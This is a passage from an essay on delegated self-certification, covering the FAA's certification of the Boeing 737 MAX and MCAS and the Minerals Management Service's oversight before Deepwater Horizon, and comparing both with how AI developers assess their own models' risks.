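# Delegated self-certification: the Boeing 737 MAX, Deepwater Horizon and AI developers' self-assessment

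## How companies come to certify themselves

In self-certification, a company declares that it or its product meets a requirement, and the regulator accepts the declaration without an independent finding. In delegated certification, the company's employees make findings on behalf of the regulator, which supervises them. People often confuse the two. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable models also run most of the tests for severe risks and publish their own conclusions. Commercial aviation and offshore drilling have relied on companies to check themselves for far longer, and each has had a disaster after independent scrutiny weakened.

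### The 737 MAX and Deepwater Horizon

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first approved in 1967. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that Boeing had added to the MAX, pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the design in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that the FAA had handed too much of the checking to Boeing.

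Deepwater Horizon was a rig that BP had hired from its owner, Transocean, to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 of the crew. The rig sank two days later and the well leaked for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Interior Department, regulated the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased offshore tracts to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them.

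### Why regulators delegate

A regulator that wanted to check every part of an airliner itself would need a staff roughly as large as the manufacturer's, and no regulator has one. In *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that set up the present American system, the FAA wrote that the industry's needs were growing faster than its own resources, and cited an estimate that its certification work had grown five-fold in fifty years. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, counted about 1,500 people in the Boeing organisation that did certification work for the FAA, and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it.

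Regulators are also short of expertise. The engineers who designed a system usually understand it better than anyone outside the company, and if a regulator hires some of them, their knowledge becomes dated once they stop designing aircraft. Delegation lets the agency draw on engineers who are still doing that work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities in the world delegate, and its members did not think the extent of delegation in itself compromised safety, so long as the regulator stayed adequately engaged.

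Delegation is meant to let the company's people handle routine matters while the regulator concentrates on whatever is dangerous or new. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and stay directly involved in the rest. But the committee cites FAA data showing that in 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

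The regulator has to know which parts of a design are risky before it can decide which certification work to keep for itself, but much of what it knows about the design comes from the applicant. Its lack of knowledge makes delegation attractive and also makes it harder to delegate the right things.

The same shortages are more severe for AI. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argued that governments' limited technical and financial resources encourage self-regulation, and that AI adds to this pressure. Jack Clark then worked at the AI developer OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was advising it. They also warned that self-regulation leaves most of the power over how AI is used with companies that have a conflict of interest.

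### Showing compliance and finding it

Under aviation law, an applicant for certification *shows* that its product meets a requirement, and the regulator or its delegate *finds* that it does.

For a new airliner, the company and the FAA first agree on which regulations apply, and then on a plan for demonstrating compliance with each. The company must carry out the analyses, laboratory tests and flight tests in the plan, and sign a statement that the aircraft complies. Approval also requires somebody acting for the FAA to judge that the demonstration is good enough. The FAA is always responsible for that judgement, even when it delegates the work.

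Distinguishing the two acts lets us ask who, if anyone, makes the finding in a given industry. The answers fall into four arrangements.

In direct findings, the regulator's own staff judge whether to believe the company's evidence and make the decision themselves. The FAA works this way on what it calls retained items, the certification tasks it keeps for its own employees. Officials making direct findings still work largely from the company's data and do not repeat every test.

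In delegated findings, the regulator authorises other people, who may be employed by the company, to decide on its behalf. Boeing does this under the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an FAA programme in which a company runs a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. During the certification of the MAX, employees who made these findings were called authorized representatives (ARs). ARs apply federal regulations as their standard, and the FAA supervises their work and can take back any task.

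A regulator may also make the decision itself but rely on what the company tells it. A government official signs the permit, and nobody at the company holds public authority, but the official lacks the time, data or expertise to check the company's claims. The MMS largely regulated offshore drilling this way. It had no formal delegation like the FAA's, so it had no designated company employees and no rules to protect their independence. This arrangement is hard to distinguish on paper from one in which the regulator makes its own findings, because the difference is in what officials do with an application, and it takes an investigation or an insider to establish that.

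Lastly, a company may declare that it has met a standard it wrote itself. Most AI developers' self-assessment works this way. The developer writes a safety framework, a document that lists the severe risks it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. It then runs the tests and may publish a risk report, which argues how much danger its models pose. No public official or delegate has to agree. Some developers also invite a third-party audit, in which an independent body examines them with access to non-public information, but the company can disregard the result unless a regulator requires the audit and acts on it.

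Clark and Hadfield thought self-regulation lacked political accountability. They distinguished self-regulation from management-based regulation, in which the law requires a firm to assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them, and penalises a firm that has no plan or breaks it. The plan may or may not need outside approval. Recent AI laws have moved some developers towards management-based regulation, but a legal duty to follow their own frameworks does not settle who checks that they have done so.

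Boeing's ARs were closer to independent reviewers than most AI developers' evaluators are. They were Boeing employees, but they applied rules that Boeing had not written, and the government could revoke their authority.

These arrangements all differ from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. An agency can delegate a great deal without being captured, or be captured even though its own staff make every finding. The two problems may reinforce each other, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure believed that the FAA had both. But they need different remedies, because taking work back from a company does little good if the officials who take it back defer to the company anyway.

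### Two different certificates

Press accounts of Boeing "certifying its own aircraft" often don't make clear what Boeing certifies. A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. Each design needs only one, which the FAA may later amend. Every aircraft that leaves the factory also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which identifies the aircraft by serial number and confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

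The distinction matters for the crashes because the flaw in MCAS was part of the design. An inspector who checked a new MAX perfectly against its approved drawings would still have passed it.

The distinction between certifying a design and certifying a finished aircraft also matters for reading later news. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* dates the limits on Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates to 2019 for the MAX and to 2022 for the 787, the latter because of production faults. The FAA (2025) allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks, and the FAA (2026) restored the power for all new aircraft of both models in July 2026. The trade news service ch-aviation (2026) reported that Boeing had lost the ability to "certify its own aircraft" after the crashes, which is fair for finished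 aeroplanes but easy to misread as referring to designs. The magazine Airways specified that the decision did not concern the type designs. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure confused the two at one point, writing that the MAX "received its airworthiness certificate" in March 2017, when the FAA had issued an amended type certificate.

### From individual designees to company units

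The US government has used private people to examine, test and inspect aircraft since at least 1927. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began to appoint engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners as individual designees, who performed particular tasks on the government's behalf. A designated engineer could work for a manufacturer and be paid by it, but the agency chose the engineer and dealt with them directly.

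Delegation to whole organisations began in the 1950s, when makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers were multiplying faster than the agency could add staff. Later schemes included one for repair stations in the 1960s and one for major repair data in 1978. The legal basis is the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which let the head of the FAA delegate to a qualified private person any matter related to issuing a certificate, or to the examination, testing and inspection behind it. The provision is now section 44702(d) of title 49 of the US Code, and it allows the FAA to withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason.

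The 2005 ODA rule merged the FAA's schemes for delegating to organisations into one. It opened the programme to any qualified organisation and any function the statute allows the FAA to delegate. One commenter asked for a list of inherently governmental functions that could never be delegated to a company, but the FAA declined to include one in the rule. Boeing moved to the new system in 2009 and used it for the 787 and then the MAX.

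The ODA rule changed who the engineers answered to. It separates the ODA holder, the parent company, from the ODA unit, the group inside it that makes the findings. The FAA gives its authority to the organisation, and the unit's members, in the agency's words, "are not considered appointed by the FAA". The company selects, trains and periodically assesses them, following a manual that the FAA approves. Boeing and others complained that the FAA still meant to review the names of the people selected, which they thought contrary to the idea of overseeing a system instead of individuals. The FAA answered that it would review them until a company had proved that it could choose well, and that experienced companies might eventually choose without review.

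Others, including the unions representing the FAA's technical staff, objected from the opposite side. One commenter predicted that systems oversight would be less specific and less technical and would eventually reduce safety. The FAA disagreed, saying that organisational designees already produced approvals as good as its own and that managing a few organisations would free its staff for more critical work. It based this forecast on its experience with earlier schemes, most of which were much smaller in scope than the certification of a large airliner by its maker.

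The agency also insisted that the programme "does not introduce any type of self-certification". It argued that a designee performing a delegated function represents the head of the FAA and is, for that purpose, legally distinct from the employer and independent of it. On the definitions given above, the FAA was right. To support that independence, the rule requires the company to give unit members enough authority to do the work and to prevent conflicting duties or other interference from affecting it. The FAA may inspect the company's facilities and records at any time.

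Still, the duty to prevent interference falls on the company, which has the most to gain from interfering. Pressure from an employer on a person who is meant to make findings for the regulator is called undue pressure, and distance from the regulator adds to the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's procedures required unit members to try to resolve any difficulty inside the unit first. Members could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of compliance, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. Individual designees, under the older system, did not have to go through a unit to reach the FAA.

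The FAA is still shifting delegation from individuals to organisations. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an American trade association for aviation businesses, reports that a revised FAA order will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs, again because organisations take less effort to manage.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

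Whether company employees can in fact judge independently is an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it.

Accident investigations provide the most detailed evidence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews, and investigators can use such material to establish who knew what, and when. But they start from a disaster and reason backwards. The committee examined only Boeing's ODA, so it could not say how often the same arrangement had worked well. Crash counts can't show this either, because fatal crashes are so rare. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average at one for every two and a half to three million flights.

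Surveys and audits cover ordinary projects that end without an accident. They can show how common undue pressure is, or whether inspectors look at the right things. But they measure what people report and the state of the files, so any conclusion about an aircraft's safety is an inference.

The United States reorganised offshore regulation after 2010 and tightened aircraft certification after the MAX crashes, so outcomes can be compared before and after these reforms. But the companies, their managers and market conditions changed in the same years, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in outcomes to any one reform.

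Theory and field experiments are better at establishing cause and effect. A model can show when a firm has reason to report honestly, and an experiment can randomly assign different rules to different auditors. No aviation regulator will do this with airliners, so the experiments come from other industries, and anyone who relies on them has to argue that the results apply more widely.

The record of AI developers needs no such argument, because it concerns the companies in question. It can show whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, at least where they were specific enough to check, but much of it comes from the developers themselves.

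## What investigators found about the certification of the 737 MAX

The official inquiries into the 737 MAX largely agree on what happened to MCAS during certification but differ on how much of it to blame on delegation.

### MCAS from design to approval

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions at high angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that without extra software the design risked failing the FAA's handling requirements at high speed. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software in the flight control computer that pushed the nose down at a high angle of attack by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

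Pilots normally use the stabiliser for trim, which means balancing the aircraft so that they do not have to keep pressing on the control column. In MCAS, Boeing used the stabiliser to change how heavy the column felt. The Joint Authorities panel considered this a new use of a control surface, one the regulations had never anticipated.

The MAX carries an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down in ordinary flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports more than 20 activations on the Lion Air flight and four on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft after the crashes and listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated activations as the second.

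In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. Minutes obtained by the House committee record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to keep the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 system that also moved the stabiliser automatically. In a September 2020 letter, Boeing told the committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name. The committee pointed out that the letter left out the decision about how to describe MCAS to outsiders, which was in the same record.

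Boeing had a large financial interest in letting 737 NG pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million in discounts to Southwest alone. In 2013, Boeing managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a check on the measured speed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

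Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

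Hours after the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from its flight crew manual. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets pilot training requirements, agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing should have revisited its safety analysis after the redesign. According to the House committee, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more components failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, which ranks failures by severity. The summary arrived just before official flight testing began, too late to influence the design.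 The details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal "coordination sheets".

Some of those assumptions were weak. Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so its probability could not exceed one in ten million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failing by the probability of the aircraft being in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly), which it put at one in a thousand. The system itself could therefore fail once in ten thousand hours and still pass (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The panel said that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for selecting flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

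Boeing also assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered manageable. The calculation covered only a single activation.

The FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash.

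### How much of the work Boeing did

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32 percent. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took these counts from the Transportation Department's inspector general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found that delegation increased during the project, though it estimated that the FAA initially delegated about 40 percent of the certification plans.

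People often cite a higher figure, 96 percent. The online article *Organization Designation Authorization*, for instance, says that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify that share of its own work. The figure appears to come from a July 2019 New York Times report, which attributed it to an FAA official. It describes Boeing's work in general a year after the MAX's approval, not the certification tasks for the MAX itself.

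The figure for the MAX itself is 87 percent. Other published percentages measure different things. *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*, an article from the Washington watchdog group POGO, quotes the inspector general's 2015 finding that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. AVweb gives a figure of more than 90 percent for certification work on new aircraft and parts across the industry, citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The 94 percent mentioned earlier covers four manufacturers together.

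Even an accurate count of the tasks delegated to Boeing gives a trivial task the same weight as a vital one. The more important finding is that the FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those to Boeing as well.

This was contrary to the purpose of the system. The FAA says it stays directly involved in certifying any "new and novel features". The Joint Authorities panel thought MCAS should have counted as novel. Boeing had used a system of the same name on a military tanker, but the MAX's version worked differently in important ways. But neither Boeing nor the FAA designated MCAS as safety-critical. The panel could not tell how Boeing and the FAA chose which items to bring to FAA staff's attention, whereas other authorities have published criteria such as novelty and past experience. If the choice depends on how the company describes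 a feature, presenting MCAS as part of an older system can affect who reviews it.

### What the authorized representatives did not pass on

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four occasions when Boeing's ARs knew something important about the MAX and did not tell the FAA.

In one case, an authorized representative (AR) concurred with the 2013 decision about speed trim, and the committee found no evidence that the AR told the FAA about it.

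Another concerned a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this in at least six versions of its coordination sheets between 2015 and 2018. At least four ARs knew about it, and none told the FAA. Boeing confirmed that it had no record of giving the FAA any of these sheets, and said that it had no obligation to do so.

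In June 2016 MCAS activated repeatedly during a test flight while the pilot was trying to trim the aircraft. An AR asked whether pilots could cope with this, and what would happen if the angle-of-attack readings were wrong. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Pilots on both fatal flights ended up in that position. Boeing concluded that the behaviour violated no real requirement and made minor adjustments. The AR did not take the concern to the FAA.

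The last case involved an alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. It was meant to be standard on every MAX, but the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional display, so it was inoperative on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017. An AR agreed to delay the fix until 2020 and did not tell the FAA. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

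The committee conceded that not all of this broke FAA rules. ARs formally had to judge whether Boeing had shown compliance with a given requirement. No rule specifically required them to report a worrying test result, a doubt about the design or a decision about what to call it. Once Boeing had decided that repeated activation violated no requirement, an AR who accepted this had nothing to report. Boeing more clearly broke the rules over the disagreement alert. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but Boeing had made it part of the approved design and so, as the manufacturer, had to deliver it in working order. A reform law of December 2020 has since required companies to disclose safety-critical information.

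Fear and habit may also have mattered. Boeing's procedures had ARs take difficulties to the company's own unit first. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that individual designees under the older system knew they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. Some ARs saw that the arrangement was failing. One wrote in February 2016 that some Boeing groups described their test plans in detail and others gave no details, so there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

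These records consist largely of emails and minutes from the time, so they are good evidence that the ARs did not pass information on, but weaker evidence that the ARs were acting for Boeing against the FAA. On the test flight, the AR saw the danger and argued about it with colleagues. An independent reviewer might have asked the same question, but would also have had someone outside Boeing to ask.

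### What the inquiries concluded

Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) took the Joint Authorities Technical Review to show that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators, while AVweb's *Review Panel* took it to show that the FAA had delegated too much. The review supports both readings. It noted that the FAA had known something about MCAS, but the information was so fragmented, and spread across such disconnected groups, that FAA staff could hardly have recognised what it meant.

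The Joint Authorities panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the existing rules for deciding that the MAX could be certified as a version of an older aircraft. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reached a similar conclusion about the whole certification process. But it also found that this process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, and that the FAA had not completely understood Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. It added that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that the people making findings were independent enough.

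A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was more favourable to the existing system, and in January 2020 it recommended that the FAA continue to delegate. It reported that a range of experts had all said the MAX would not have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of amending the old one. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure doubted this. It cited a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX and called the conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new application would have had to meet modern rules on crew alerts.

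The House committee's verdict was the harshest. It blamed excessive delegation, regulatory capture and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing. Part of its evidence for capture had little to do with delegation. FAA specialists had raised problems with the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and with lightning protection for the 787, but FAA managers overruled them and sided with Boeing.

In December 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee published an investigation of the FAA's safety oversight, which drew on 57 whistleblowers and did not focus on the MAX's certification. It suggested that poor inspector training and coziness with industry could have contributed, but said it was impossible to determine by how much. The FAA had left more than half of the committee's requests for information unanswered or incomplete. The committee also concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one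 official test during the FAA's re-examination of the MAX after the crashes, apparently with the complicity of an FAA test pilot. If so, the FAA's presence did not ensure that the test was independent, even under intense public scrutiny.

These bodies had different interests and access. Democratic staff wrote the House report and a Republican chairman directed the Senate inquiry, so criticism of the FAA came from both parties. None of the FAA employees on the Joint Authorities panel had worked on certifying the MAX. The panel did not see what Boeing's briefings to FAA staff about MCAS contained. Its recommendations did not require agreement among its members, which makes them less authoritative than its joint findings.

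### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone prosecution and drop the charge if the company meets certain conditions. The settlement totaled more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and included a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In the accompanying statement of facts, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. The pilots concealed that MCAS could operate at low speeds, so the group left it out of its report on pilot training. Prosecutors said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it.

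Forkner was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors alleged that he had discovered the low-speed function in a simulator in November 2016 and kept it from the FAA. In a message to a colleague at the time, he wrote that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and said that Boeing's engineers had not told him how MCAS had changed. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of all four wire fraud counts before it.

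Boeing's admission is hard to reconcile with Forkner's acquittal. Boeing had strong reasons to settle, and no court tested the statement of facts it accepted as part of the settlement. The jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to defraud Boeing's airline customers. Its verdict doesn't establish that the FAA knew what it needed to know, and the other inquiries found that it did not.

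In May 2024, months after a panel blew off a MAX in flight, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December 2024. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said he did not agree that dropping it served the public interest, but he lacked the authority to refuse.

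The charge concerned a decision the FAA had never delegated. Staff in its Aircraft Evaluation Group set the training requirements. If Boeing's admission is accurate, the company deceived officials who were making the decision themselves.

### Whether delegation caused the failure

The best expert support for blaming delegation comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They argued, plausibly, that if the FAA's specialists had understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle how to deal with an unusual feature. Writing one would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

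But some people at the FAA knew about the redesign. Test pilots from its Seattle certification office took part in flight tests that the redesign affected. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the office did not pass the information to the other FAA offices that needed it. The committee blamed this partly on the lack of a central authority in the FAA overseeing the whole project. Taking work back from Boeing would not by itself have fixed that.

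The decision on pilot training is the most useful comparison because it involved the same aircraft, company and agency but no delegation. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group did not know how powerful MCAS had become when it agreed to remove the system from the manual and decided not to require simulator training. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that some of the inspectors on the board that evaluated the MAX lacked sufficient training. So a task the FAA kept went wrong for much the same reason as the tasks it delegated, namely that the people deciding lacked basic facts about the system.

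Some of the errors came from the FAA's own guidance. The four-second response time that Boeing assumed allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a problem and three seconds to react. The Joint Authorities panel traced the three-second figure to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and found no studies to support it. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. One whistleblower told the Senate committee about an informal test with three crews in a 737 NG simulator, which did not have MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabiliser, and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it. Three crews are too few to establish a typical time, but their results are consistent with NASA's. An FAA engineer who followed the agency's guidance could have accepted Boeing's assumption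 as readily as an AR did.

The rules for modified aircraft had a similar gap. Because the MAX was a new version of a certified design, the review covered only what Boeing had changed and whatever those changes affected. Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them. The rules, which applied to both FAA staff and ARs, did not direct anyone to examine how the sensors affected MCAS.

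The FAA knew that the lithium batteries in Boeing's earlier 787 were a novel fire hazard, and in 2007 it set nine special conditions for them. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying the aircraft took 200,000 hours. Yet in January 2013 two batteries failed within weeks of each other, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. The House committee counts this against delegation, since Boeing developed the 787 under the ODA programme, but the case is also evidence that regulators can study a known risk and still miss a flaw.

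The evidence suggests that concealment explains the mistaken training decision better than delegation does. Concealment explains less well why FAA test pilots who knew about the redesign did not tell their colleagues, or why the agency relied on old assumptions about reaction times. Delegation and concealment also reinforce each other. The more findings a company makes for itself, the fewer occasions outsiders have to ask about things it would prefer not to mention. If the people who make those findings have no duty to volunteer what they know, the company can keep a regulator uninformed without lying.

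A case investigation can establish links like these in detail, but it cannot divide the blame between them. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS activated on the next flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser's trim system. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the crew of flight 610 never learned of it. A working sensor, a fuller log entry, a second sensor input to MCAS or a call from an AR to the FAA might each have prevented the crash. Each failure may have been necessary for the crash, but none was sufficient. Which one people call *the* cause depends largely on which they think somebody should have prevented.

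The case also cannot show how the FAA would have done without delegation. The panel believed that FAA involvement would have improved the design. That is an informed judgement, but the panel also concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have made FAA specialists aware of key details of MCAS, including which signals it used and how far it could move the stabiliser. Even if the FAA had kept the task, an engineer who read those documents carefully could still have approved the system. To catch the flaw, the engineer would have had to ask Boeing for information they did not contain.

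## What investigators found about offshore regulation before Deepwater Horizon

The MMS made its own permit decisions, so FAA-style delegation cannot explain the blowout at the Macondo well. But the inquiries found that officials had checked very little of what BP told them. The inquiries disagree about why, and about whether closer checking would have prevented the blowout.

### Three jobs in one agency

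Interior Secretary James Watt created the MMS by order in 1982. According to *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, he did so after a commission found that the US Geological Survey could not manage royalty collection. The agency was responsible for leasing, revenue and safety. More drilling helped with the first two, but safety sometimes required officials to slow companies down or refuse them.

Congress knew the MMS had problems. In June 2010, at the House Committee on Natural Resources hearing *The Deepwater Horizon Incident*, subcommittee chairman Jim Costa counted roughly 20 oversight hearings on the agency since 2007.

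President Obama appointed a National Commission to investigate the disaster, chaired by Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president. It reported in January 2011. The Commission wrote that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" (quoted in Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Graham and Reilly told Congress that politicians wanted lease revenue while companies wanted more access and faster permits, and that over many years this pressure had often pushed the MMS to put revenue and permits above safety (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011).

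The investigators also noted that the United States had the highest reported rate of deaths per hour worked in offshore drilling among its peers (Britain, Norway, Canada and Australia), but the lowest reporting of injuries. They inferred that American companies were failing to report many injuries. The death rate suggests that American waters were more dangerous to work in, but it does not show that the government's interest in revenue was the cause.

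An incentive to promote drilling, as the Commission put it, explains the MMS's record better than a desire for revenue does. The agency did raise large sums. At the March 2008 auction where BP bought the Macondo block for $34 million, the high bids came to a record $3.7 billion, and the Interior Secretary, Dirk Kempthorne, told reporters that the agency had "won the championship". But in 2002 and 2004 the Interior Department adopted rules that let some offshore operators pay lower royalties, in order to encourage drilling. And in five earlier reports, going back to 1995, POGO mostly accused the MMS of letting oil companies pay too little.

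### Rules that followed the industry

Some MMS rules referred to standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. The rule on inspecting blowout preventers, for instance, required operators to follow the API's Recommended Practice 53. Graham and Reilly said that technical industries often set their own standards because few people have the expertise and the government cannot match the salaries that companies pay them. However, a regulator that relies on the industry's standards has to wait for the industry to write them.

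Crews pump cement into a well to hold its steel casing in place and to stop oil and gas from leaking past. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce described how the Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated this work in *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010). In June 2000, the MMS observed that it had let companies use their own judgement about how to cement wells, and questioned whether this had worked. The Offshore Operators Committee, which represented 70 companies, said it would oppose any prescriptive requirements. In February 2003, the MMS left such requirements out of its final rule and said it would consider the matter again once an American Petroleum Institute committee had finished writing guidelines.

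Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, published a separate and more detailed account of the blowout, the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). The report notes that in August 2000 the MMS raised a related danger with an API working group, which was that oil and gas could flow up the outside of the casing. The group wrote two recommended practices in response, one of them dated May 2010, the month after the blowout. *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* (Eilperin and Higham, 2010) reports that in May 2010 the MMS also finalised a rule on controlling undersea pressures that it had not written itself.

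The MMS also tried to require safety management systems, under which a company identifies the hazards of each operation in advance and analyses the risks again whenever it makes a significant change to equipment, procedures or staff. The API had published a voluntary recommended practice for these systems. In June 2009 the MMS proposed to make a system compulsory. The API and the Offshore Operators Committee objected that voluntary programmes, flexible enough to suit "the corporate culture of each company", would work better. The MMS had not finished the rule when the Macondo well blew out ten months later. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the agency's successor made the API's practices mandatory in October 2010.

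This rule bore more directly on the accident than any other the MMS failed to adopt. The chief counsel's team found that BP changed its plans for the well repeatedly, up to the last minute, and had no formal way of assessing whether a change made the well more dangerous. An analysis of each change might have led someone at BP to notice how the risks were adding up. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought even the October 2010 rule was inadequate for preventing major accidents, partly because it did not require companies to reduce risk to any particular level. A company could therefore have complied by producing the paperwork, without changing how it operated.

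### What officials checked

At the time of the explosion, the MMS had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. It had employed 55 in 1985, and since then the number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water had risen from 65 to 602. Inspectors had to visit every facility at least once a year and every working drilling rig at least once a month, and the deepwater rigs were the farthest from shore. In February 2010, the Interior Department asked for money to hire six more inspectors.

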